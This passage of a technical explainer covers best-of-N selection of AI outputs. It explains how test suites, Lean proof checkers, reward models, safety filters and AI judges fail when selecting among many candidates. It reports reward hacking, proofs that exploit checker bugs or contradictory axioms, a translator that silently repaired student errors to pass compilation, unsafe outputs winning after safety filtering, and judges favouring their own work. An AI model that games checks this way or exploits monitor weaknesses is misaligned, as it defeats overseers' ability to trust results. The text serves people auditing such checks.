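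False accept rates also change with the generator. On the same Python exercises that Stroebl and colleagues used, Iyengar found that the share of wrong solutions that pass the original tests rose with model ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the 2024 result, which measured the share of passing solutions that are wrong. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong solutions pass, while a weak one is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong solutions pass. If all correct solutions pass, 3% of the strong model's accepted solutions are wrong, against 12% of the weak model's, because the strong model produces far fewer wrong solutions to begin with. A false accept rate measured on last year's model is therefore a poor guide to the rate for this year's.

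### What a pilot can predict

Iyengar's main proposal is a method called SPLIT. It estimates the rates from a small *pilot*, a set of tasks for which someone has labelled every candidate as correct or wrong. It then uses the formula to choose how many candidates to generate, which models to use, and how often or how strictly to check. Iyengar tested it on public data from seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and software engineering, with 26 models and 175 agent systems. A typical pilot had 8 to 64 candidates per task, and Iyengar then scored the method on tasks outside the pilot.

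A version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight in every setting, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one. "Always use the strongest model", for example, fell about 12 points short on mathematics problems, because small budgets did not cover even one attempt by that model. The 175 agent systems had no check in common, so the test on them was narrower and measured only how often at least one of many attempts is correct.

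Majority voting is not a pass-or-fail check, but it too can miss a correct candidate. Given up to 10,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 98% of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. The accuracy of majority voting over the same answers stayed near 43%.

When an agent has only one attempt, a check can lower its success rate. On SWE-bench Verified, one agent solved 32.5% of the problems when it submitted its only patch unchecked, but 25.1% when an AI check could reject the patch, because some rejected patches were correct and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar scores a missing patch and a wrong patch as equally bad, so the check may still be worth having where a wrong patch does damage.

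### Proof checkers

Selection works best when f is practically zero. The chance of success is then 1 − (1−tp)^N, which approaches 100% as N grows. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is correct. With a perfect check, 1,000 attempts succeed 63% of the time, and every accepted result is correct. With the test suite from the worked example, the success rate would stay below 1% however many attempts were made.

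Formal proof comes close to this ideal. In Lean, a language for formal mathematics, a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules. Nobody needs to trust the AI that wrote the proof or count the failed attempts before it. The remaining loopholes are mostly in the software around the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let an incomplete proof appear to succeed. At least three published solutions by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on that bug. A proof can also use an added axiom that assumes the result. An overseer should use a patched version of Lean, list the axioms behind every accepted proof, and run `comparator`, a stricter checking tool from the Lean community.

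The kernel certifies that the formal statement has been proved, but somebody still has to check that the statement means what was intended. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a number divided by zero is 0. A translation written without accounting for these conventions can look right but mean something else. In one benchmark of combinatorics problems, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a theorem whose assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them. A search over many candidate proofs is good at finding proofs that exploit such contradictions, and the kernel will correctly accept them. Across about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five benchmarks, their automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked demonstration that the statement was false, empty or otherwise unsound.

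Translation into Lean often involves selection too, because an AI rewrites a sentence until the result compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it as well-formed. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that does this for students' proofs. Experts judged that the translation changed the meaning of 18 out of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 out of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, that prevented the step from compiling. The compile check therefore selected for translations in which the system had silently repaired the slip, despite an instruction in its prompt to preserve mistakes.

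For the same reason, a formal proof does not establish that a written proof published alongside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. The formal theorem holds, but one lemma in the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean version needs five and reaches its weaker bound by a different argument. Anyone who wants to reuse that lemma has to check the written argument separately.

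*FaithformBench* (2026) suggests testing a formal statement by trying to prove its negation. If that succeeds, the statement is false, and either the translation or the original claim is wrong. The test cannot detect a statement that is true but different from the intended one, so a person who knows the subject still has to read the statement. This takes less work than reviewing code, because even a thousand candidate proofs of one theorem share a single statement, which the reader has to approve only once, preferably before the search begins.

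### Strengthening the check, capping attempts and abstaining

Outside formal proof, the first step is usually to lower the false accept rate, even if that raises the false reject rate somewhat. Suppose a stricter check passes only half of the correct candidates but just 1% of the wrong ones. With p still at 0.2, the ceiling rises from 70% to 93%. At N = 16, selection returns a correct result for 78% of tasks and a wrong one for 6%, both better than with the original check. At N = 4, it returns a correct result for only 34%, so a strict check needs more attempts. Adding a second check as accurate as the original would also lower f to 1%, but only if the two make independent mistakes, which AI judges often do not.

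Breaking a good answer on purpose is a quick way to find a weak test suite. *Veritas* (2026) removed one piece at a time from the reference patches of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and for 36 of 106 tasks the official check still gave full marks to an incomplete patch. The suite should also be run on several correct solutions that differ from the reference, to see whether it wrongly rejects any. Some tests should stay hidden from the generator until selection is over. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 22% of the patches that passed a set of AI-written tests failed withheld ones. After the agent had revised its patches using the visible tests, the figure was 25%.

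The best cap on attempts depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a correct result is worth 1 and an accepted wrong one is worth −c, each further attempt on a task that is still open adds a − cf(1−p) on average. When all tasks are equally hard, this amount never changes sign, so the best cap is either zero or as many attempts as the budget allows. In the worked example, the best cap drops to zero when c rises above 2.4. When difficulty varies, the tasks still open get harder with each round, and a cap between these extremes becomes best. For the mixture of easy and hard tasks described earlier, the best cap is three attempts at c = 1 and one attempt at c = 4.

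A cap on attempts is useful only if the system can *abstain* when it reaches the cap, returning nothing and reporting that it found no acceptable candidate. Some systems instead return the last attempt, even though it failed the check. In the worked example, a candidate that failed the check has a 1.4% chance of being correct. It is better to pass the task to a person and report how many attempts failed.

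All of these choices depend on estimates of p, t and f, which a pilot can supply in a few days. In such a pilot, the current model generates eight candidates for each of 50 typical tasks, and people label all 400, including those the check rejected. If 80 are correct and the check passes 76 of them, t is 95%. If it passes 32 of the 320 wrong ones, f is 10%, with a margin of about three points either way, which puts the ceiling between 65% and 77%. The true margin is wider, because candidates for the same task tend to share their mistakes. If the check passes none of the 320, f could still be as high as 1%.

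The labels have to come from stronger evidence than the check itself. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) sensibly requires anyone who records an error in a test to have run a patch that demonstrates it. Labellers should also suspect the check as readily as the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its own checks, 24 of them false rejects, and all but one were at first blamed on the model.

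When planning from the pilot, it is more accurate to apply the formula to each task and then average the results than to apply it to the average success rate. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from a set of 128 MATH problems 27% of the time on average. Applying the formula to that average predicts that ten attempts will include a correct answer for 96% of the problems. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

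## Selecting with a reward model, alone or after a safety filter

When a pass-or-fail check selects the output, the check's precision limits how often that output is correct. When a reward model selects the highest-scoring output, a larger pool can lead to a worse choice with a higher score. *Overoptimization*, also known as reward hacking, means selecting so hard on a proxy that real quality falls while the proxy score rises.

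### How quality falls while the score rises

Suppose a language model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and a reward model scores every correct answer above every ordinary wrong one. But one output in 1,000 is an exploit, a wrong answer that scores higher than any correct one, perhaps because its layout is very polished. Best-of-N succeeds when the N candidates include a correct answer and no exploit. The probability of this is 0.999^N − 0.799^N, the chance that there is no exploit minus the chance that every candidate is an ordinary wrong answer.

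| N | 1 | 4 | 24 | 256 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer returned | 20% | 59% | 97% | 77% | 37% |

Up to 24 candidates, enlarging the pool mainly makes it more likely to contain a correct answer. After that, almost every pool has one, and further candidates mainly raise the chance of an exploit, a wrong answer that the reward model scores too highly. Beyond about 1,600 candidates, selection does worse than taking a single output. The winning score never falls as the pool grows, and a standard accuracy test would not raise concern, because when the reward model compares a correct answer with a wrong one, it ranks the correct one higher 99.9% of the time.

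Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of outputs, then selected outputs with a proxy and scored the selected outputs with the gold model. As the proxy selected from more candidates, the gold score first rose and then fell.

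For best-of-N, the gold score followed the formula R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the selected outputs' divergence from the model's ordinary outputs. The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes the damage. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. If the gold score peaked at N = 100, losing the entire gain would take about 5 million candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

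The decline is much slower here than in the worked example, where the gain was gone at 1,600 candidates. The formula describes GPT-3-era models judged by another model, and anyone using a different reward model has to measure the constants again.

### Why a small average error gives little protection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that in bad cases the shortfall of best-of-N grows in proportion to ε√N, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs. Quadrupling the number of candidates can therefore double the shortfall.

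An average does not show where the errors are. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 could mean an error of 0.05 on every output, or an error of 0.8 on one output in 256 and none on the rest. In the second case, a pool of 256 has a 63% chance of containing at least one badly scored output, and if its score is too high, it will probably be selected.

This is a worst case, and many reward models behave better. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four patterns as N grows: quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper calls the point where quality peaks in the rise-and-fall pattern the *hacking threshold*.

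Their theorem that quality can change direction at most once, whatever the true measure of quality, is too strong. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, in which quality can change direction as many times as it does along the reward model's ranking, but no more. Stopping at the first decline is therefore safe only if quality has a single peak along that ranking.

### Quality by score rank

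Gui and colleagues start by sorting a model's outputs by score. Let u be an output's position in this order, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at that position. The expected quality of the best-of-N winner is then

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The expected quality of the output selected from N candidates is a weighted average of quality over score ranks. At N = 1 all ranks count equally, and as N grows the weight moves towards the top ranks. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or recalibrating them without changing that order doesn't change which candidate is selected.

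An extra candidate changes the result only if it outscores the current winner. With N candidates, its value therefore depends mostly on whether quality is still rising with score near the N/(N+1) quantile, which is the 97th percentile when N is 32. A defect confined to the top 0.1% of scores can shift the average result by at most 1% of the quality range when N is 10, but by up to 63% when N is 1,000, so tests on pools of 32 cannot show that selecting from 1,000 is safe.

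Whether quality keeps rising at the highest scores depends on how the scoring errors are distributed. An extreme score can mean that the output is good or that the error is large. Suppose a correct output has quality 1, a wrong one has quality 0, and the score is quality plus an error. The table gives the factor by which each score multiplies the odds that the output is correct. A factor of 1 means the score gives no information about correctness, and a factor below 1 means the output is less likely to be correct than a random pick.

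| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors, 3 degrees of freedom | Normal errors, twice as wide for wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 | practically 0 |

The first three columns use errors of scale 1, and so do the correct outputs in the last column. Large normal errors are so rare that a very high score is strong evidence of a good output, and quality keeps rising slowly with N. Laplace errors have a heavier tail, and quality levels off. Student-t errors have an even heavier tail. Huge errors are common enough that a huge score is almost no evidence of a good output, so quality peaks and then falls towards that of a single unselected output. With 3 degrees of freedom and half of the outputs correct, the best N is 11. Less noise would raise the peak but would not change the best N much.

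In the last column, the scores of wrong outputs vary more than those of correct ones, so nearly all extreme scores belong to wrong outputs, and best-of-N ends up worse than picking at random. In one simulation of this kind, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

### Failures in real pools

Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in public data from four 2024 language models, with 32 answers to each question. The questions covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and short Python exercises. They scored the answers with 13 reward models, which gave 65 combinations of reward model and task. In 59 of them, the top eighth of answers by score was better than the average answer. It was worse in the other six, all of which were on the Python exercises.

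With the reward model Eurus-7B, accuracy on those exercises peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. With Starling-7B, accuracy fell with every increase in N, and the loss reached 16.5 points. With Nemotron-340B, a much larger reward model, accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

The top-ranked wrong programs looked better than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, more often defined the requested function, and more often came with documentation and an explanation outside the code. They less often included examples or built-in checks. These are only correlations, but the same features could easily impress a person skimming the top-ranked programs.

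Failures also depended on which model had written the code. The eighth of programs that Eurus-7B scored highest beat the average by 13.0 points when Llama 3 8B had written them, but fell 12.7 points below it when Claude 3 Haiku had. A value of N that is safe with one generating model may be harmful with another, so a team should repeat the test whenever it changes that model.

To see whether a check could predict these failures, Gui and colleagues split the questions in each combination into two halves. If the four top-ranked answers in one half were worse than average, they used that half to choose a cap on N, then measured the benefit on the other half. Each half was used once for choosing, which gave 130 tests. A cap clearly helped in nine of them. When one of those nine was paired at random with one of the other tests, comparing the quality of their top-ranked answers correctly identified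 the one where the cap helped 98% of the time.

Ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 97%. On the six failing combinations, the reward models ranked between 39% and 54% of pairs correctly, where chance is 50%. Anyone who had tested them on Python exercises beforehand would have rejected them. The check of top-ranked answers is still useful because it shows which values of N are affected and can reveal a reward model that is accurate overall but unreliable on the answers it ranks highest.

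A separate experiment used 256 answers per mathematics problem. The only clear decline came when the researchers gave the reward model Tulu-3 8B the answers without the questions. Accuracy then peaked with 4 candidate answers and was 6.0 points lower with 256. The decline did not recur when they kept the usual chat format and replaced each question with a placeholder, so the altered format probably contributed. An overseer should therefore check that a reward model receives its input in the format its developers intended.

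### Ranking after a safety filter

Many systems first discard outputs that a safety model marks as harmful, then use a reward model to pick the best of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) separates two problems with this method. *Contamination* means that some unsafe outputs pass the filter. *Amplification* means that the unsafe share increases further when the reward model chooses among the outputs that passed.

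In the simplest test, a simulation, 39% of outputs are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the remaining 60%. One in 40 of the outputs that pass is therefore unsafe. Safe outputs have a true quality of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on safe outputs and 1.0 on unsafe ones.

When the output with the highest reward-model score was selected from those that passed the safety filter, 2.3% of the selected outputs were unsafe with one candidate (N = 1) and 99.96% were unsafe with 8,192. In a pool of 8,192, about 3,200 safe outputs and only about 80 unsafe ones pass the filter. But the unsafe outputs' scores vary so much that the best of them scores around 2.6, compared with around 1.5 for the best safe output. The filter worked equally well at every N, and picking at random among the outputs that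 passed kept the unsafe share near 2.3%.

Two variations confirm the explanation. When Wachi and colleagues gave both groups the same error size, the unsafe share fell to zero by N = 32. When they removed the unsafe outputs that had passed the filter, the share was zero at every N. Amplification therefore requires both that some unsafe outputs pass the filter and that the reward model gives some of them very high scores.

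The test on language models used 714 adversarial prompts, most of them harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 responses to each prompt, Llama Guard 3 filtered them, and a reward model ranked those that passed. A separate classifier judged whether the chosen response was unsafe. With the Beaver reward model, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%, although the responses, filter and safety labels were the same.

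Dividing the unsafe choices into two kinds explains the reversal. In some cases every response that passed was unsafe, so the reward model had no safe option. In others a safe response was available, but an unsafe one outscored it.

| Unsafe share of choices | No safe response available | Unsafe response outscored a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| N = 1, either reward model | 9.1% | 0% |
| N = 256, Beaver | 1.6% | 11.7% |
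| N = 256, Skywork | 1.6% | 5.3% |

A larger pool almost always contains a safe response, which cut the first kind from 9.1% to 1.6% under both reward models. But it also gives unsafe responses more chances to score highly. Under Beaver, the highest scores went disproportionately to unsafe responses, so this effect outweighed the benefit of a larger pool. Under Skywork, safe responses reached the highest scores more often, and the larger pool helped. Safety tests of the filter alone would have given the same result for both reward models.

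A repeat with a different filter, ShieldGemma, and the Beaver reward model gave a smaller increase in unsafe results, from 12.1% at N = 1 to 14.8% at N = 256, with standard errors of about one point. These percentages count only prompts for which at least one response passed the filter. ShieldGemma blocked every response to 14% of prompts at N = 1 and to 1% at N = 256, and the system returned nothing for those prompts. As a share of all prompts, unsafe results therefore rose from about 10% to about 15%. As with resubmitted patches, an overseer should count unsafe results per request as well as per answer.

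The safety labels came from another fallible model, so the exact rates are uncertain. The experiments used independent candidates. An agent that revises its output after seeing the reward model's score could exploit errors faster, but Wachi and colleagues did not test this.

### What the remedies fix and cost

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on N | Avoids pool sizes at which bad top-ranked outputs take over | Labelled pools for each task and generator |
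| Softer selection | The top score no longer always wins | A setting to tune; weakens a good ranking too |
| Pessimistic selection | Limits drift from ordinary outputs at any N | Often too cautious to benefit from a large pool |
| Penalty for unfamiliar outputs | Marks down outputs on which the scores are least reliable | An extra model; also marks down good unusual outputs |
| Voting over resampled winners | A single freak score cannot win | Works only where outputs share a short final answer |
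| Better reward model | Corrects the ranking itself | Preference data and training |

#### Capping N

The simplest remedy is to cap N, the number of candidates, which also saves computation. One set of labelled pools is enough to estimate the result for every N up to the pool size. Suppose people label pools of four candidates and find that, from lowest-scoring to highest-scoring, the candidates are correct 10%, 30%, 60% and 50% of the time. A single random candidate is correct 37.5% of the time. Drawing two of the four at random and keeping the higher-scoring one gives 50%, as does using all four. Drawing three gives 52.5%, so the best cap is three.

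The cap on N should be chosen on one half of the tasks and tested on the other half, because the N that scores best on a set of tasks tends to look better on them than it really is (the winner's curse). In experiments by Gui and colleagues, caps chosen this way raised accuracy by 9.2 points on the six failing combinations and by 0.85 points on average over all 65.

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the hacking threshold from a sample of outputs that have both reward-model scores and true scores. It also needs labels, but a stronger and more expensive model can supply them.

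#### Softer and pessimistic selection

*Soft best-of-N* picks the winner at random, giving each candidate a probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is its score. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and at very large λ the rule becomes ordinary best-of-N. When Khalaf and colleagues made a reward model wrong about only the top 5% of responses, a well-chosen λ improved average quality by about 10% over best-of-N with about 50 or more candidates. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that, under a related rule, the winner's expected scoring error stays finite as N grows. In the comparison by Gui and colleagues, soft selection did about as well as a cap, gaining 9.2 points on the failing combinations and 0.68 overall.

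Huang and colleagues proposed a pessimistic rule that limits how strongly selection can concentrate on a few outputs. Wachi and colleagues adapted it for use after a safety filter. Their version clips extreme scores, sets a cutoff, and draws one candidate with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. In the simulation, it kept the unsafe share between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. The mathematically guaranteed upper limit on that share is much higher, about 34% with the same settings, but it does not rise as N grows.

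With a good reward model, the pessimistic rule can choose unsafe responses more often than plain best-of-N. In the language-model test with Skywork at N = 256, it chose an unsafe response 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-N. The pessimistic rule protects against a bad ranking by staying close to the mix of outputs that passed the filter, so it sometimes passes over the top-scoring response. Skywork's highest scores went mostly to safe responses, and the filtered mix contained a larger share of unsafe ones. Removing those from the mix requires a better filter, not a different selection rule.

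#### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, also find the pessimistic rule too conservative, because it treats all unusual outputs alike. They propose calculating a separate penalty for each output. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal response to ordinary outputs. Its predictions are poor for outputs unlike those it learned from, and the system subtracts the prediction error from the output's score. Training the network requires example prompts but no human labels, and the penalty takes about as much computation as the original score.

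They tested it on answers by Llama-3.2-3B with 512 candidates per question.

| Accuracy at N = 512 | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. This means the reward model is unsuitable for the task, which a team that tested only the combined score would not notice. Part of the benefit also seems to come from format. In one example, the penalty moved a long wrong answer without the required final line from 1st place to 996th out of 1,000.

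The penalty can also make the selector reject an unusual output that is correct. In the login repair, a selector that favours familiar outputs could easily have picked the half-second wait over the lock.

#### Voting over resampled winners

The resampling rule by Rakhsha and colleagues draws many random subsets of the candidates and takes a vote among the subsets' top scorers. The subsets must be much smaller than the pool. If they were as large as the pool, the overall top scorer would appear in about 63% of them and always win. With subsets of 11 from a pool of 128, the overall top scorer appears in only 8%, so one inflated score has little influence.

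On 500 mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B and the reward model ArmoRM, this rule reached 62.9% accuracy, compared with 51.6% for best-of-N. Most of the improvement came from voting itself, since a plain majority vote without a reward model reached 60.7%. When the most common winner is wrong, the rule almost always returns it, whereas best-of-N is sometimes right by luck.

#### Improving the reward model

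Replacing Beaver with Skywork, with no other change, halved the unsafe share at N = 256, a larger reduction than the pessimistic rule could achieve with Skywork's ranking. But finding or training a better reward model is usually the most expensive remedy, and the returns from more training data diminish quickly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this rule, doubling the gain achievable with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

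The same work gives a rule of thumb for the cap. The divergence that a reward model can support grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to the task, and the divergence of best-of-N grows with the logarithm of N, the number of candidates. N can therefore rise at most in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

A more accurate reward model may also delay the drop in quality at large N without preventing it. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with heavy-tailed errors, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in quality from N = 12 to N = 32 and made the later decline smaller. A team that installs a better reward model and raises N at the same time should therefore label new pools at the new size.

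## Selecting with another AI as judge

A team without the preference data to train a reward model can describe its criterion to an AI judge in ordinary language. This takes little setup, but several details of the prompt can change which candidate wins.

### Grading, comparing and the details of the prompt

A judge can grade each candidate separately or compare candidates in pairs. Grading 16 patches takes 16 calls. Comparing every pair takes 120 calls, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A knockout needs only 15 comparisons, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best patch. When grading, the judge can reject every candidate, whereas a comparison only shows which of two is better. But grading can produce ties. If five of the 16 patches share the top grade of 9 out of 10, a tie-break rule has to choose among them, and many programs simply take whichever came first.

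If the system accepts any candidate graded above a pass mark, the team should set the mark again whenever the generating model changes. Iyengar found that with 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B passed a fixed mark more often than wrong answers from the smaller 8B model. The difference disappeared when each generator had its own mark, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The same precaution makes sense for an AI judge's grades.

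| Detail | What can go wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The judge favours a position | Run each comparison in both orders; rotate longer lists so that every candidate takes every position |
| Length and polish | Longer or smoother text wins without being better | Pad a candidate with text that adds nothing, and judge it again |
| Rubric | The judge changes its standard to suit a candidate | Fix the points to assess before the judge sees any candidate |
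| Visible authorship | The judge reacts to a name | Show the same text under different names |
| Hidden authorship | The style still reveals the source | Rewrite all candidates in one style, and judge them again |

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of patches in both orders. In 70 pairs it picks the same patch both times, in 24 it picks whichever came first, and in 6 whichever came second. The judge had no stable preference in 30% of the pairs, even though the bias looks mild when measured by how often the first position wins (118 of 200 comparisons, or 59%). Running some pairs twice in the same order shows how much of this inconsistency is chance. A pair whose verdict reverses when the order is swapped should count as a tie and go to another check.

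*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to position and wordiness among the known biases of AI judges. *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reviewers gave scientific papers higher scores after a language model had polished the text. These effects may differ between judges, so a team should test its own judge with its own prompt instead of relying on someone else's results.

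Hiding which model wrote a patch means removing model names, signatures and telltale comments, then running every patch through the same code formatter. Some stylistic habits will remain, such as adding many small helper functions.

### When a judge prefers its own output

In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models recognise their own outputs and favour them, a bias known as *self-preference*. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

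*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found self-preference in all of them. The bias was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively weak in GPT-4o. In most cases it changed significantly when the prompt included a reference answer, which is another reason to test the exact prompt in use. The evidence for favouritism within a model family is weaker. Among models based on Qwen, nine of the 12 scores measuring one model's preference for another were positive, but nine or more would be positive about 7% of the time if each score were equally likely to be positive or negative.

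A judge that picks its own output may be right, because a strong model often does produce the best candidate. To identify unfair self-preference, an evaluator needs separate evidence of quality, such as known correct answers or grades from people. Even with that evidence, self-preference can be hard to distinguish from ordinary error. If a model got a question wrong, the question is probably hard for that model, so it is likely to misjudge anyone's answer to it.

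*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates self-preference from poor judgment by also testing the judge on answers from a model of similar ability. For example, if a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one in 30% of pairs, and prefers the other model's wrong answer in 28%, only 2 percentage points are due to self-preference and the other 28 are due to poor judgment.

On MATH-500, this correction reduced the measured self-preference of 11 models by 98.76% on average, and five ended at zero or below. Results varied widely between models, however. Llama 3.2 3B went from 30.6% to −5.1%, while Qwen2.5-72B went from 54.1% to 20.0%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of the 11 models still had a statistically significant preference for their own answers. Self-preference is therefore real, but uncorrected figures can greatly overstate it and misidentify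 which models show it most.

AI judges can favour AI writing in general, not just their own. Li and colleagues took 100 real submissions to a machine learning conference and had DeepSeek models write papers on matching topics. The models predicted results instead of running experiments, and the researchers capped each claimed improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper. A reviewing system built on GPT-5.5 gave the AI-written papers significantly higher scores, a preference human reviewers did not share. The pattern also held with reviewers built on Gemini and DeepSeek models, so using a judge from a different model family than the generator did not remove it.

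Before the experiment, the GPT-5.5 reviewer had matched the conference's accept-or-reject decision on 80 of 100 human papers. So a judge can pass validation on human work and still be unfair when human and AI work compete. The GPT-5.5 reviewer also kept giving low scores to human papers on subjects such as risk and fairness, even after several revisions, although human reviewers considered those papers valuable.

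The effect of self-preference depends on which models wrote the candidates. If one model wrote them all, as in the login repair, a judge that prefers that model's work favors them all, which has little effect on which one wins but can still lead the judge to accept a pool it should have rejected. If several models wrote them, self-preference can decide the winner, so a user of Cursor's `/best-of-n` command should check whether the parent agent runs on one of the competing models. With a single generator, the greater danger is that the judge makes the same mistakes as the generator. If the judge and the coding agent both treat a half-second wait as a cure for the login fault, the judge will miss the problem with attempts 2 and 4.

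### Why more judges may not help

Adding judges and taking a vote corrects a mistake only if the judges don't all make it. Goel and colleagues reported in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable, and that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

Iyengar measured how often AI judges accept the same wrong answers, using verdicts from eight judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. A third of the answers were accepted by at least six judges. On average, a judge accepted about half of the answers, so if their mistakes had been independent, only about 15% of the answers would have been accepted by six or more.

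Whether voting helps depends on how it changes two rates. Let T₁ be the share of correct candidates that a single judge call accepts, and F₁ the share of wrong ones. Let T_k and F_k be the same shares when a majority of k calls decides. The precision ceiling from the success formula depends on the ratio of these two rates, so voting lowers the ceiling when

F_k/F₁ > T_k/T₁,

that is, when voting increases the acceptance of wrong candidates by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

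Suppose there are 100 correct and 100 wrong candidates, and each call to the judge has a 90% chance of accepting each correct one. In the first case, the wrong candidates are convincing, and each call has a 70% chance of accepting each wrong one. In the second case, that chance is 40%.

| Calls per candidate | Convincing: correct and wrong accepted | Precision | Less convincing: correct and wrong accepted | Precision |
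|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 and 70 | 56% | 90 and 40 | 69% |
| 3 | 97 and 78 | 55% | 97 and 35 | 73% |
| 9 | 100 and 90 | 53% | 100 and 27 | 79% |

A majority vote amplifies the verdict most calls give on a candidate. Adding calls therefore makes a wrong candidate more certain to be rejected if most calls reject it, and more certain to be accepted if most calls accept it. Accepting more wrong candidates doesn't by itself lower precision, because voting also accepts some correct candidates that a single call would have rejected. If each call accepted wrong candidates 55% of the time, a majority vote of three calls would accept them 57% of the time, but precision would still rise from 62.1% to 62.8%. In this example, three calls give lower precision than one only when a single call accepts between 60% and 90% of wrong candidates.

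Iyengar's judges met the condition on MATH-500. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, and the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. The rate of correct final answers barely changed, moving by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, so the extra calls were mostly a waste of money. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. With 64 candidates, they raised the success rate by 4.8 points.

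Extra judge calls also use money that could pay for more candidates. When a judge call cost as much as a candidate, always using nine calls scored 1.7 points below the best plan on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Always using one call scored 0.1 points below the best plan on MATH-500 and 2.6 points below it on GPQA. The best number of calls on GPQA was therefore often between one and nine.

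A team can settle the question for itself by running a labelled pilot. Several judges assess the same correct and wrong candidates, and the team counts how many of each win a majority. It should keep the results separate by task, because judges' accuracy changes with difficulty. A forecast based on rates averaged over all GPQA questions was a gain of 10 points, but the real gain was 4.8. The pilot should also include other kinds of selector. Selection by a score that combined many judges and reward models reached 86–93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, however, it reached about 43%, worse than a single judge call.

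A stricter voting rule can help when a majority vote does not. In the convincing case above, requiring all three calls to accept would raise precision from 56% to 68%, but it would reject 27 of the 100 correct candidates.

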